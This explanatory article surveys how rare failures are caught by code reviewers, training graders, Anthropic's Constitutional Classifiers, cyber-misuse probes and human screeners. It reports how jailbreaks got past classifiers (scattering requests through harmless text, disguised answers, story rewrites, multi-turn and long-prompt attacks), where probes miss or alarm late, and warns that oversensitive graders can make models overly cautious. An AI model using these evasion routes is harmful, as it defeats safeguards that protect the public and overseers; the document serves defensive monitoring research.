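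A code change after a review comment is only a rough sign that the comment was right. A developer may accept a needless suggestion because that is quicker than arguing, or ignore a correct one. Trębacz's talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* describes several comments that she thought were wrong until an hour of investigation showed that the reviewer was right. Experienced engineers whom OpenAI hired to judge comments on other people's code also found the task hard.

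Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, studied agents' review comments on 341 open-source Python projects. Developers had marked 54.8% of 2,267 Codex comments as resolved, compared with 72.9% for GitHub's Copilot and 67.2% for Cursor. But the researchers also read 470 discussions of unresolved comments from the three agents, and in 114 of them the developer had accepted the advice without marking the comment as resolved. In another 112, the code was intentional. Only 67 of the comments were incorrect. These discussions may not be typical, since fewer than 7% of the unresolved comments had a reply.

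*Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) found that developers accepted 36.4% of the reviews by another reviewer, CodeRabbit, and rejected 56.3%. The measures differ so much that these figures are little help in judging which reviewer is best.

All of these rates are based on comments the reviewer made, so bugs it missed do not affect them. This matters most when Codex reviews its own work, because the same model may overlook the same mistakes when writing and reviewing code. Trębacz and colleagues took the similar rates of 46% and 53% as a sign that the reviewer remained effective on Codex's code, while acknowledging that the two kinds of pull request differ. But if the reviewer overlooked the same bugs it had missed while writing, it would not comment on them, and the 46% could be just as high.

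They did test recall on problems that people had already confirmed. The reviewer's recall was consistently higher on code written by people than on Codex's code, and it fell faster on Codex's code when the reviewer had less time to think. An earlier reviewing model had found these problems, so the test could not include bugs that both models missed. Trębacz and colleagues report that fewer merged pull requests later needed bug fixes, which is better evidence about misses, but they give no figures. They also worry that developers will treat a review without comments as proof that the code is safe.

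### Graders used in training

OpenAI also uses automated checks to grade code while training Codex, and it deliberately makes them more sensitive than the reviewer it gives developers. Trębacz and colleagues argue that a training grader should catch as many mistakes as possible, even if it raises more false alarms. The grader can also use extra information about the task, so it relies less on guesses about what a developer intended.

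Suppose that half of the solutions in training are faulty, but only 5% of the changes that developers submit are. Two hypothetical graders would compare as follows:

| | Sensitive grader | Precise grader |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 95% | 70% |
| False alarm rate | 30% | 2% |
| Share of rewarded training solutions that are faulty | 7% | 23% |
| Precision on developers' changes | 14% | 65% |

The sensitive grader rejects 30% of the correct training solutions, but this mostly wastes computing time, because nobody has to read the false alarms. A miss is worse because it rewards the model for a faulty solution, which makes similar ones more likely. On developers' changes, six out of seven of the same grader's rejections would be wrong.

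False alarms in training do little harm only if they fall roughly at random on correct solutions. If a grader flagged every file deletion, the model would learn never to delete files, even when a user asked it to. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model trained too heavily to satisfy an oversensitive grader may become overly cautious or write in a stilted way.

### Listing possible errors and then checking them

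A designer can also combine a sensitive model and a strict one in a single monitor. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes OSVerify, a system that does this for mathematical proofs. One model, the proposer, lists possible errors in the whole solution and in each of its halves and quarters. Another, the validator, receives the full solution and one proposed error at a time, and decides whether the error is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. It repeats this 16 times for each proposed error. The solution's score is the highest share of "serious" verdicts that any proposed error received.

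People who edited CriticGPT's comments did the validator's job by hand. The validator must be strict because a single confirmed error is enough to reject a solution. If the proposer lists ten baseless errors in a correct proof and the validator has a 1% chance of wrongly confirming each one, the chance of a false alarm is almost 10%.

Nie and colleagues compared OSVerify with a simpler method that asks a model 16 times whether the whole solution is correct and counts the votes. The table shows each method's recall on wrong solutions when it could reject at most 5% of correct ones. All three columns use the same open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b:

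| Test | Voting | OSVerify | OSVerify with trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam competition problems | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| Research-level problems | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

OSVerify also did better than voting on the research-level problems when both were given the same amount of compute. Training the validator helped most when the method was not allowed to reject any correct solutions. Under that limit, recall on the Putnam problems was zero with the untrained validator and 85.8% with the trained one.

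The training used no inserted errors. For correct solutions, the researchers labeled every proposed error unfounded. For wrong solutions, they gave the untrained validator the reference answer and had it judge each proposed error five times. They labeled an error real if the validator judged it serious at least three times, and discarded the rest. The labels therefore relied on information that the finished validator would not have, much as OpenAI's training graders can use information that a deployed reviewer lacks.

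These results somewhat overstate performance, because the researchers chose each threshold using the same solutions they tested on. They also designed OSVerify for the opposite imbalance, in which correct solutions are rare and experts waste time on wrong ones. A 5% false alarm rate is tolerable there, but in the running example it would mean about 500 false alarms.

With stronger models, the method has found errors that nobody inserted. Nie and colleagues ran it on 11 mathematics preprints from OpenAI. It found mistakes in every one, and human experts confirmed them. The papers' main conclusions held after correction.

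### Corrupting a step of reasoning

Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, returned to inserted errors but had software insert them. They wanted to train process checkers, which judge each step of a chain of reasoning and not only its answer. Their method works as follows:

1. Build a chain of logical steps and verify each with a symbolic prover, a program that checks whether a conclusion follows from given facts and rules.
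2. Pick a step in the middle and corrupt it in a way that suits the rule it uses, for example by applying the rule backwards.
3. Check that the corrupted step really is invalid. For most types of error, this means confirming that it does not follow from the steps before it.
4. Recompute all the later steps as if the corrupted one were true.
5. Translate the correct and corrupted chains into ordinary language with the same names and background.

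The recomputation matters because without it, a checker could find the error by spotting an inconsistency with later steps. A contractor who edits one line of a program and leaves the rest alone may create such an inconsistency. Sharing the names and background between the two chains, like Karne's rewriting of harmless requests, leaves fewer irrelevant differences for a checker to learn.

Chi and Wang used the trained checkers to choose the best of eight solutions to logic problems. The average score rose from 0.528 to 0.591 with one small model and from 0.567 to 0.615 with another. They then tested the first model on finding errors in mathematics, which the training data did not cover. Its F1 rose from 4.1% without the training to 10.0% with 5,000 examples and 19.2% with 20,000, which is still far too low for a usable monitor.

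Chi and Wang note that their templates produce a limited range of errors and may not cover those that language models make in open-ended reasoning. The prover guarantees that each inserted error is real, but more examples from the same templates would not add any missing kinds.

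## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and their false alarms

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers stop a language model in the middle of an answer, so a false alarm leaves someone without help on a legitimate request. A wrong comment from a code reviewer, by comparison, wastes a few minutes of a developer's time.

The classifiers guard Claude, Anthropic's language model, against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such requests, but some users get round the training with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer anyway. Building a weapon would require answers to many questions, so Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks, which work on most of the questions in a field. Nearly all requests to Claude are harmless, and the classifiers have to catch the rare harmful ones without blocking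 harmless questions from chemistry students and biologists.

### Training data from written rules

Anthropic generated training data for its classifiers instead of waiting for real weapons requests to accumulate. It first wrote a "constitution", a list of rules about which content is allowed, such as recipes for mustard, and which is forbidden, such as recipes for mustard gas. Claude then generated prompts and answers for every allowed and forbidden category. Anthropic translated these into other languages and rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks. It also added a fixed set of harmless questions from a contractor to reduce false alarms.

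The rules about allowed content matter as much as the forbidden list because they add harmless chemistry and biology to the training data that resembles the forbidden kind, so the classifier can't succeed by flagging every mention of a toxic substance. Rewriting examples from all the categories also makes the classifier less likely to treat an odd style as proof of harm, as Karne's classifier did when only the harmful requests had indirect wording.

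When a new kind of attack appears, Anthropic can edit the constitution and generate new examples. But the examples of failures are all synthetic, and even the harmless examples may differ from what users ask. *Constitutional Classifiers++* suggests improvements for future versions, including training data closer to real traffic and synthetic examples aimed at the boundary between allowed and forbidden content.

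### From 0.38% to 0.05%

Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours attacking Anthropic's prototype, and none found a jailbreak that drew detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. The original *Constitutional Classifiers* paper of 2025 also describes a revised version, which increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation. On 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, the success rate was 86% without the classifiers and 4.4% with them.

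Anthropic measured the increase in refusals on a random sample of 5,000 conversations, where it amounted to about 19 extra refusals. In its February 2025 announcement, Anthropic described the increase as not statistically significant. In a week-long public trial that month, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours attacking the system. Four of them got detailed answers to all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak.

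The system Anthropic described in January 2026 flagged 0.05% of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 during a month-long shadow deployment, in which the classifiers scored real conversations without blocking them. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, reports that this rate is 87% lower than the original system's.

The two figures measure different things, however. The 0.38% is an increase over an unguarded model's refusals, while the 0.05% is the share of all traffic that the new system flagged, including any real attempts to get help with weapons. A closer comparison is with a rebuilt version of the 2025 design, which refused 0.073% of production traffic, so the new system's rate is about a third lower. The rebuilt version is a separate system with its own threshold, so its 0.073% is not a revised value for the earlier 0.38%.

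Anthropic set the rebuilt system's threshold using WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations with ChatGPT, so that the system refused 0.1% of them. As in anomaly detection, this sets the false alarm rate without needing examples of real failures, provided that WildChat contains few weapons requests. Using the same rate for every classifier also makes their miss rates comparable. In production, the rebuilt system and its successors each refused less than 0.1% of traffic.

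An average false-alarm rate can hide which users get the false alarms. When Anthropic compared a probe with classifiers under the same 0.1% false-alarm limit on WildChat, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers did.

Measuring rates this low also requires a large sample. In 5,000 conversations, a rate of 0.05% would produce an average of 2.5 flags and a rate of 0.1% would produce 5, so the two rates would be hard to distinguish. Even at rates this low, most flags will be false if real attempts are rare enough.

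### Scoring an answer as the model writes it

The 2026 system scores each answer token by token as Claude writes it (a token is a word or piece of a word). Its first stage is a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of Claude's activations at each token and outputs the log-odds that the exchange is harmful.

Each training label covers a whole exchange, so a harmless opening can be labeled harmful because of what follows it. Suppose two exchanges share a harmless opening, and only one goes on to something harmful. The probe is trained on that opening once with each label, so if it gives the opening a score of p, its cross-entropy loss there is −ln(p) − ln(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.5. The probe would learn to score the opening 0.5, which is far too high if the system blocks an answer as soon as the score crosses a threshold.

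Anthropic's softmax-weighted loss gives more weight to tokens with higher scores. If z_t is the log-odds at token t, then

w_t = exp(z_t / τ) / Σ exp(z_s / τ), summed over every token s in the exchange

loss = Σ w_t × cross-entropy(label, z_t)

The temperature τ sets how uneven the weights are. When τ is near zero, only the highest-scoring token counts, and when it is very large, all tokens count equally. Anthropic used τ = 1.

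Take an exchange of four tokens, where the probe gives log-odds of −4 to the first three and 3 to the last:

| | Each of the first three tokens | Last token |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | −4 | 3 |
| Score | 0.018 | 0.953 |
| Weight | 0.0009 | 0.997 |
| Cross-entropy if the label is "harmful" | 4.02 | 0.05 |
| Cross-entropy if the label is "harmless" | 0.02 | 3.05 |

If the exchange turns harmful at the last token, the probe has scored all four correctly. A plain average of the cross-entropy would still be 3.03, because it penalises the low scores on the opening. The weighted loss is only 0.06, so the probe can keep scoring the opening low.

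If the whole exchange is harmless, the last token is a false alarm, and the plain average is 0.78 while the weighted loss is 3.04. The ratio between them grows in longer exchanges. With 999 tokens at −4 and one at 3, the plain average is 0.02 and the weighted loss is 1.6, about 76 times as much. The heavier penalty reflects the harm a false alarm does in use, where one flag blocks the rest of the answer.

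The loss is still high when the probe misses a harmful exchange completely. If every token scores −4, the weights are equal and the loss is 4.02. The weights have to increase with the signed log-odds rather than with their absolute value. Weighting tokens by the probe's confidence in either direction would put 89% of the weight in the four-token example on the opening, which caused the original problem. Focal loss also concentrates training on part of the data, but it compares scores with labels, while these weights depend only on the scores.

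Anthropic also smooths the log-odds by averaging them over 16 tokens during training. If one token jumps to 10 while the 15 before it are at −4, the average is −3.1 and the system raises no alarm. In use, the system keeps a running average instead, which only requires storing one number.

To test these choices, Anthropic used about 7,000 exchanges from people who had tried to jailbreak its models, none of whose attempts were in the training data. Every version of the probe had the 0.1% budget on WildChat. The version with neither weighting nor smoothing let the most attacks through. Adding either one helped, and adding both worked best. Reading all of Claude's layers also helped, and the probe that did so let through about 1.4% of attacks. That was better than a small fine-tuned language model and almost as good as one based on Claude Haiku 4.5.

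### The arithmetic of the cascade

The probe reuses activations that Claude has already computed, so running it on every exchange takes almost no extra compute. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier based on Haiku 4.5, which clears about 99% of what it receives. Out of 10,000 exchanges, the classifier receives about 550 and the system flags about 5. If the probe blocked exchanges by itself at the same threshold, users would face 110 times as many refusals.

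An earlier cascade used two language models. The first used a third as much compute as the second and passed about 10% of traffic to it, so the average compute per exchange was 1/3 + 0.10, or 0.43 of a second-stage check. With a probe that uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5% of traffic, the average is 0.055, about an eighth as much.

The drawback is that each stage can miss failures. If the probe sends 95 of 100 harmful exchanges to the second stage, and the second stage catches 95% of those, the cascade catches about 90. The second stage can't catch the five that the probe missed, so the first stage's threshold has to be low. In the earlier cascade, Anthropic set it so that the first stage sent on the vast majority of known attacks.

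The false alarm rate also depends on whether the two stages make the same errors. Suppose the second stage would flag 0.1% of harmless exchanges if it saw all of them. If its errors were independent of the probe's, only 5.5% of the exchanges it would wrongly flag would reach it, and the false alarm rate would be 0.0055%. If the probe passed on all of them, the rate would stay at 0.1%. A designer can use the reduction to lower the thresholds and catch more failures. An attack that both stages miss counts as only one miss, so if the second stage missed only the five attacks that the probe had already missed, the cascade would still catch the other 95.

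Anthropic's second stage does not simply overrule the probe. It combines the two scores:

final log-odds = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

Here, there are also fewer misses when the two scores have different errors, because one high score can make up for the other being low. If the scores have random errors of equal size with correlation ρ, averaging them multiplies the error by √((1 + ρ)/2), which is 0.97 when ρ is 0.9 and 0.87 when ρ is 0.5.

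On the recorded jailbreaks, the probe's scores correlated less with the Haiku classifier's than the scores of two fine-tuned language models did with each other. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two language models. Anthropic chose the weights for these combinations on the test data, which inflates the results, but equal weights worked nearly as well for the probe and the Haiku classifier.

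### How hard each system was to break

Anthropic paid outsiders to attack four systems. One was the rebuilt 2025 design, which checks the prompt and the answer separately. Attackers got past it by scattering a request through harmless material, or by having Claude disguise its answer so that it looked innocent on its own. Anthropic therefore built another of the four, an exchange classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt. The other two were the cascade of two language models and the final combination of probe and classifier.

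A "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries | Traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt 2025 design | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
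| Cascade of two language models | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system, and the attacker who found its vulnerability reported working for 30 hours. Four of the attacks on the rebuilt design got answers to all eight questions, and these took an average of 27 hours each to find. Only one attack on the exchange classifier got all eight answers, and it took 100 hours to find.

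One vulnerability is very little to base a rate on. If the final system were as easy to break as the rebuilt one, 198,000 queries would turn up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The evidence that the final system is harder to break than the two systems before it is weaker still. The final system refuses slightly more traffic than they do, so a stricter threshold may explain part of the difference. Anthropic also changed the prizes and half of the questions between campaigns. Experts outside the paid program did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade of two language models, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

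### Google's probes for cyber misuse

Requests about computer security are harder to sort than requests about nerve agents, because attackers and defenders often ask for the same thing. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise prompts that ask Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks.

Their training set was small, and 62% of it was attacks, a far higher share than in natural traffic. It had 1,928 short attack prompts, 41 attacks spread over several turns and 1,206 ordinary harmless prompts. They also list "hard negatives" but don't give a separate count. These are harmless security requests that look like attacks, such as a question about how a famous breach happened or a request to check code for weaknesses.

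Kramár and colleagues chose a threshold by minimising a weighted average of error rates, with weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on hard negatives. The weights apply to rates, so one percentage point of false alarms on ordinary prompts counts as much as ten points of misses. But a single miss counts as much as about 200 false alarms, because at a base rate of 0.05% there are 1,999 harmless prompts for every harmful one. An earlier version gave misses a weight of 1, which made a miss count as much as about 40 false alarms, and the resulting miss rates were extremely high.

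They then tested the probes on data that differed from the training and validation sets. The table compares the simplest probe, which averages its scores over the whole prompt, with the design they selected and with Gemini 2.5 Flash acting as a monitor:

| | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **False alarms** | | | |
| Ordinary coding prompts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
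| Hard negatives | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Very long ordinary prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| **Misses** | | | |
| Short attacks | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks inside very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks over several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The averaging probe missed nearly every attack inside a long prompt because the harmless text outweighed the attack in the average. If 100 tokens score 10 and 900,000 score −1, the average is still about −1. The selected probe uses the highest-scoring window of ten tokens instead.

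Using the highest score also risks false alarms, because a long prompt has many chances to trigger one. One design that Anthropic rejected relied on the highest-scoring single tokens and flagged 82% of very long ordinary prompts. Training on long prompts is another solution, but it cost 22 times as much.

Kramár and colleagues also built a cascade. The probe flags or passes the clear cases itself and sends the rest, about 8% of prompts, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The cascade had a lower weighted error than either model alone, although the uncertainty was large. Unlike Anthropic's probe, this one can raise an alarm without a second model checking the prompt.

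### Labels for parts of a conversation

Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) collected much more data for *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. They trained a probe for Beam, a language model made by their company, Reflection AI, on 52,387 conversations between users and agents. About half came from real deployment and the rest from automated attacks and outside suppliers. A language model split each conversation into chunks and labelled more than a million of them, 22% as harmful.

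Labelling chunks gives the probe harmless examples from inside harmful conversations, such as refusals and unrelated work. It also removes much of the problem with shared openings, since a harmless opening gets its own label. Alfano and colleagues applied a softmax-weighted loss within each chunk and gave harmful and harmless chunks equal total weight, so each harmful chunk counted about 3.5 times as much as each harmless one.

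Otherwise identical probes trained with one label per conversation were slightly better at identifying which conversations contained harm, but much worse at locating the harm within them.

The main probe had two thresholds, set to flag at most 1% or 5% of harmless validation conversations. The false alarm rate at a fixed threshold depended greatly on the harmless data:

| | 1% setting | 5% setting |
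|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks caught, main test | 65.0% | 93.1% |
| Harmless conversations flagged, main test | 0.98% | 5.44% |
| Harmless SWE-chat coding sessions flagged | 0.09% | 0.56% |
| Harmless security requests flagged, public test | 2.00% | 5.73% |

False alarms were about a tenth as common in ordinary coding sessions as in the main test, which contained much more security work. A developer who calibrated on coding sessions alone would get far more false alarms among security professionals. At the stricter setting, the probe flagged only about three of 3,217 coding sessions, but it missed more than a third of the harmful chunks in the main test.

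Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that had succeeded against Beam. At the 5% setting, the success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56% if an attack counts as blocked when the probe flagged it by the end of the answer. But the attacker had received no feedback from the probe, so the result is weak evidence of how well the probe would stop attackers who adapt to it.

### Alarms that come too late

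A monitor can flag nearly every harmful conversation and still raise many of its alarms too late to prevent the harm. At the 5% setting, Alfano and colleagues' probe flagged 94% of the 2,828 harmful conversations in the main test. The first alarm came before the first harmful chunk in 279 conversations, during it in 1,586, and after it in 795, or 28% of all the harmful conversations. Some of those late alarms may still have been useful, because the first harmful chunk can be a request that the model has not yet answered.

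Anthropic's test on recorded jailbreaks did not measure this delay. It counted an attack as blocked if the classifier flagged it at any point in the answer, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* acknowledges that this may understate how often attacks succeed.

De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) showed in *Detection Is Not Early Warning* that a monitor can score very well on the usual measures and still raise its alarms too late. They studied a different failure, in which a model starts repeating itself and continues until it reaches the length limit. A rule that raises an alarm only when an answer hits the limit had an AUROC of 0.999, although it can never warn of a loop in advance. For the language model Mistral, a probe with an AUROC of 0.99 raised an alarm on 99% of the loops, but only 26% of those alarms came before the loop began. The median alarm came 108 tokens after the loop began.

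This is because AUROC for a whole answer uses the highest score anywhere in it, and that score usually comes deep inside the loop. De Negri and colleagues instead fix the share of healthy answers that may raise an alarm and record where the first alarm falls relative to the start of the failure. Someone has to mark that starting point in every failed answer, which is harder than deciding whether the answer failed. When people checked an automatic judge's work, they confirmed 97% to 99% of the failures it identified, but kept its starting point in only 74% to 92% of those.

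## Airport screeners and other people who search for rare targets

People label the training examples for automatic monitors, check their alarms, and do the whole job where no automatic monitor exists. But people also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, with "prevalence" meaning the base rate. They have studied it mostly in visual search, where someone looks at an image and decides whether it contains a target, such as a weapon in a bag.

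### Miss rates in the laboratory and at work

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated the effect in 2005 with images somewhat like those that baggage screeners see. According to the summary in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007), people missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe and other colleagues repeated the experiment with baggage X-rays in 2007. According to slides by Cain, volunteers missed about 20% of the threats when half the bags held one and over 40% of the same threats when 2% did. They also raised fewer false alarms when threats were rarer.

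Airport officers show the effect too. Wolfe's group gave newly trained officers several sets of images. Most of the sets contained few banned objects, but the fourth contained many. Hopkin reports in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* that the officers did better on the fourth set and that the improvement lasted when banned objects became rare again.

The evidence on radiologists is less consistent. Fleck and Mitroff cite a large laboratory study in which the prevalence of disease had no significant effect on how accurately radiologists detected it. But Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, attributed some missed breast cancers to their rarity. In North America, screening finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

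Few laboratories can test base rates much below 1%, because volunteers would have to look at thousands of images to see a handful of targets. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (Mitroff and Biggs, 2014) avoided this problem by using data from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players search simulated X-rays for 78 kinds of prohibited item. In about 200 million trials, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time. They found only 27% of the items from the 30 kinds that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The data came from an existing game, so the rarest items may also have been harder to recognise.

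The detection rate in the game rose roughly with the logarithm of an item's frequency, so every tenfold increase in frequency added about the same number of percentage points. Detection depended on how often each kind of item appeared, as well as on how often players saw any target.

In the running example, about 4% of the monitor's 104 alarms were real, which is well within the range of these experiments. If a person reviewed the alarms and wrongly dismissed 30% of the real failures, the share of all failures caught would fall from 80% to 56%. The 30% is only illustrative, since judging a command takes more thought than glancing at a picture.

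Labelling errors are harder to detect when a labeller overlooks a failure in the test set and marks it as safe. If the monitor misses the same failure, the developer counts the miss as a correct approval.

### A stricter criterion or lost sensitivity

People might miss rare targets because they have become worse at telling targets from harmless objects, or because they demand more evidence before they say yes. Signal detection theory separates the two. It assumes that each image gives the observer some amount of evidence for a target, and that the amounts follow one bell curve for images with a target and another, lower one for images without. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is how much evidence the observer requires, measured from the midpoint between the two centres. If z converts a proportion into a position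 on the standard bell curve, then

d′ = z(recall) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(recall) + z(false alarm rate)]

Suppose an observer catches 90% of common targets with a false alarm rate of 10%. When targets become rare, recall falls to 70%. The false alarm rate reveals why:

| | Recall | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common targets | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 |
| Rare targets, stricter criterion | 70% | 2% | 2.56 | 0.76 |
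| Rare targets, lost sensitivity | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0 |

The criterion is a person's version of a monitor's threshold, and d′ corresponds to how well a monitor ranks examples.

A stricter criterion can be the right choice when targets are rare. An observer who wants to make the fewest total errors should say yes only when a target is more likely than not. At a base rate of 1% and a d′ of 2.56, the best criterion is ln(99)/d′, or 1.79, and the observer would miss about 70% of the targets. But a missed bomb is much worse than an unnecessary bag search. Under the earlier rule for weighting errors, the best criterion returns to zero if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

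In experiments, people adopt a stricter criterion for reporting a target when targets are rare, but their sensitivity changes little. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combines 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a base rate of 1–30% and one of 40–60%. The criterion was much stricter at the low base rates, with a standardised difference of 1.80. The difference in sensitivity was 0.13, and its confidence interval included zero. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices. The true shift in criterion may be smaller than 1.80, because small studies reported the largest shifts, a possible sign of publication bias. The analysis also omits more than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified, because the researchers lacked usable data for them.

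### Giving up the search too early

An observer can also miss a target without looking at it. In *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) therefore proposed that rarity changes two thresholds. The first is how much evidence people require before they call an object a target. The second, the quitting threshold, determines how long they search before they answer that there is no target. In their experiments, the first threshold and the time people took to answer "no" both changed with the base rate of targets, but sensitivity (d′) did not.

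Eye trackers can show whether people missed a target because they never looked at it or because they looked at it and failed to report it. Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) cite evidence that most misses of rare targets happen because people quit before they look at the target. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) found a more even split in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. Volunteers searched 24 shapes for a T or an O, each of which appeared in 10% of trials, and missed 32% of the targets. They never looked at the target in about 18% of the trials that had one, and they looked at it but failed to report it in about 14%.

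Getting people to search more thoroughly is difficult. Becker and colleagues list several attempts that did not remove the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare, including forcing people to wait before answering, splitting each display into two halves, and using an eye tracker to show people which areas they had not yet looked at. Having two people search gave mixed results.

Changing the question worked better. When Taylor and colleagues asked people to pick the object that most resembled the target, instead of asking whether a target was present, the effect disappeared. But people then pick an object in every image, even when there is no target, so someone still has to decide whether the chosen object is a target. When Gillies and Kosovicheva added that decision, the effect came back. So people could still rank the objects well, but made mistakes when they had to decide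 whether an object resembled the target closely enough to be called one.

### Errors that people can correct

Fleck and Mitroff offered a less worrying explanation. People who answer "no" hundreds of times in a row get into a rhythm, and may press the key for "no" just before they register the target. If so, they notice the mistake a moment later and could correct it.

They asked 20 volunteers to look for a tool among pictures of toys, clothes, birds and food. Half of the volunteers could press a key to reverse their previous answer. The table shows miss rates:

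| Images with a tool | No correction possible | Correction possible |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Before making corrections, the second group had missed 27% of the rarest tools, about the same share as the first group. They used the key almost entirely to correct misses. The volunteers who could not make corrections slowed down after missing a rare tool, although nobody had told them about the error.

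Fleck and Mitroff's data don't justify their conclusion that rarity has no effect when people can correct their answers. The miss rate still rose from 4% to 10%, and ten people who each saw 20 of the rarest tools are too few to rule out an effect. Sensitivity is also hard to measure in such an easy task. At the lowest base rate, the volunteers without the correction key averaged less than one false alarm each in 980 images.

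Wolfe's group had evidence against the explanation that people miss rare targets because they answer too quickly. In the 2007 study, they slowed people down with "speeding tickets" for very fast answers, but miss rates stayed high. Fleck and Mitroff replied that people might have started searching later, or that the delay was too short to stop the habitual "no". Wolfe and Van Wert then put targets in 98% of the simulated bags. False alarms rose, as a shifted criterion predicts, but people did not answer "yes" any faster, so haste could not explain those errors. In 2009, Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe reported that people often miss some kinds of rare target even when they can correct themselves.

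Hasty keypresses probably account for many misses in fast, simple searches and fewer in slow, difficult ones. But an undo button is easy to add, and a reviewer who approves hundreds of agent actions an hour could use one if the system waits a few seconds before carrying out each approved action.

### Inserting fake threats

Many countries require airports to use threat image projection, which makes threats less rare for screeners. The software inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. When the screener flags it, the software immediately shows that the threat was fake. Airports use these fake threats to keep screeners alert and to measure how many they catch, whereas OpenAI inserted bugs into code to train its critics. Under EU rules, screeners who catch too few have to retrain and pass a test before they go back to work.

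The measurements depend on how realistic the fake images are. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners at a European airport to rate 600 of these images. The screeners judged about a third of them unrealistic. In some, the threat seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. In others, it lay where no attacker would put it, as with a gun on top of a small purse. The screeners found fault with 65% of the images with a threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with one inside a bag, where clutter makes a poor fit harder to see.

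Screeners at this airport caught 88% of the fake threats. Riz à Porta and colleagues expect screeners to catch a smaller share of real threats, because unrealistic images are usually easier to spot. Screeners could also learn to look for signs that an image is fake instead of looking for weapons, much as Redwood's classifier may have learned to recognise the style of the attacks. The scores are still useful for comparing screeners, since those who catch more fakes also do better on a certification test.

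It is less clear how much the fakes help screeners detect real threats. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rates rose at airports that adopted the system, compared with airports that had not. But the performance data are secret, so outside researchers cannot work out the best insertion rate. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting known cases was no more sensitive than having two people read each scan.

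### Practice with frequent targets

Wolfe's group tried seven remedies in the 2007 study, and *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one worked. In that one, the researchers interrupted the search for rare targets with short bursts in which targets were common and people learned after each answer whether they were right. People then found more of the rare targets in the rest of the session, when they got no feedback, but they also raised more false alarms. Adding a different, common target to the search did not help people find the rare one.

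Becker and colleagues compared a burst with the airports' method of spreading extra targets through the work. Volunteers searched 250 displays for a T, which appeared in 10% of them. Some got a burst of 50 extra displays, half with a T. Others got 50 extra displays scattered through the session, all with a T, which raised the overall share of targets to 25%. Both methods improved detection on the original 250 displays by a similar amount, without raising false alarms. But false alarms were so rare in this task that a small loosening of the criterion might not have shown up.

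The benefit depended on what the extra targets looked like. When people had to look for both a T and an O, and every extra target was a T, they got better at finding Ts but no better at finding Os. The more often a letter appeared as the extra target, the more people improved at finding it. Eye tracking suggested that this was because they looked first at shapes resembling the more frequent extra target, so they were less likely to quit before they reached that letter.

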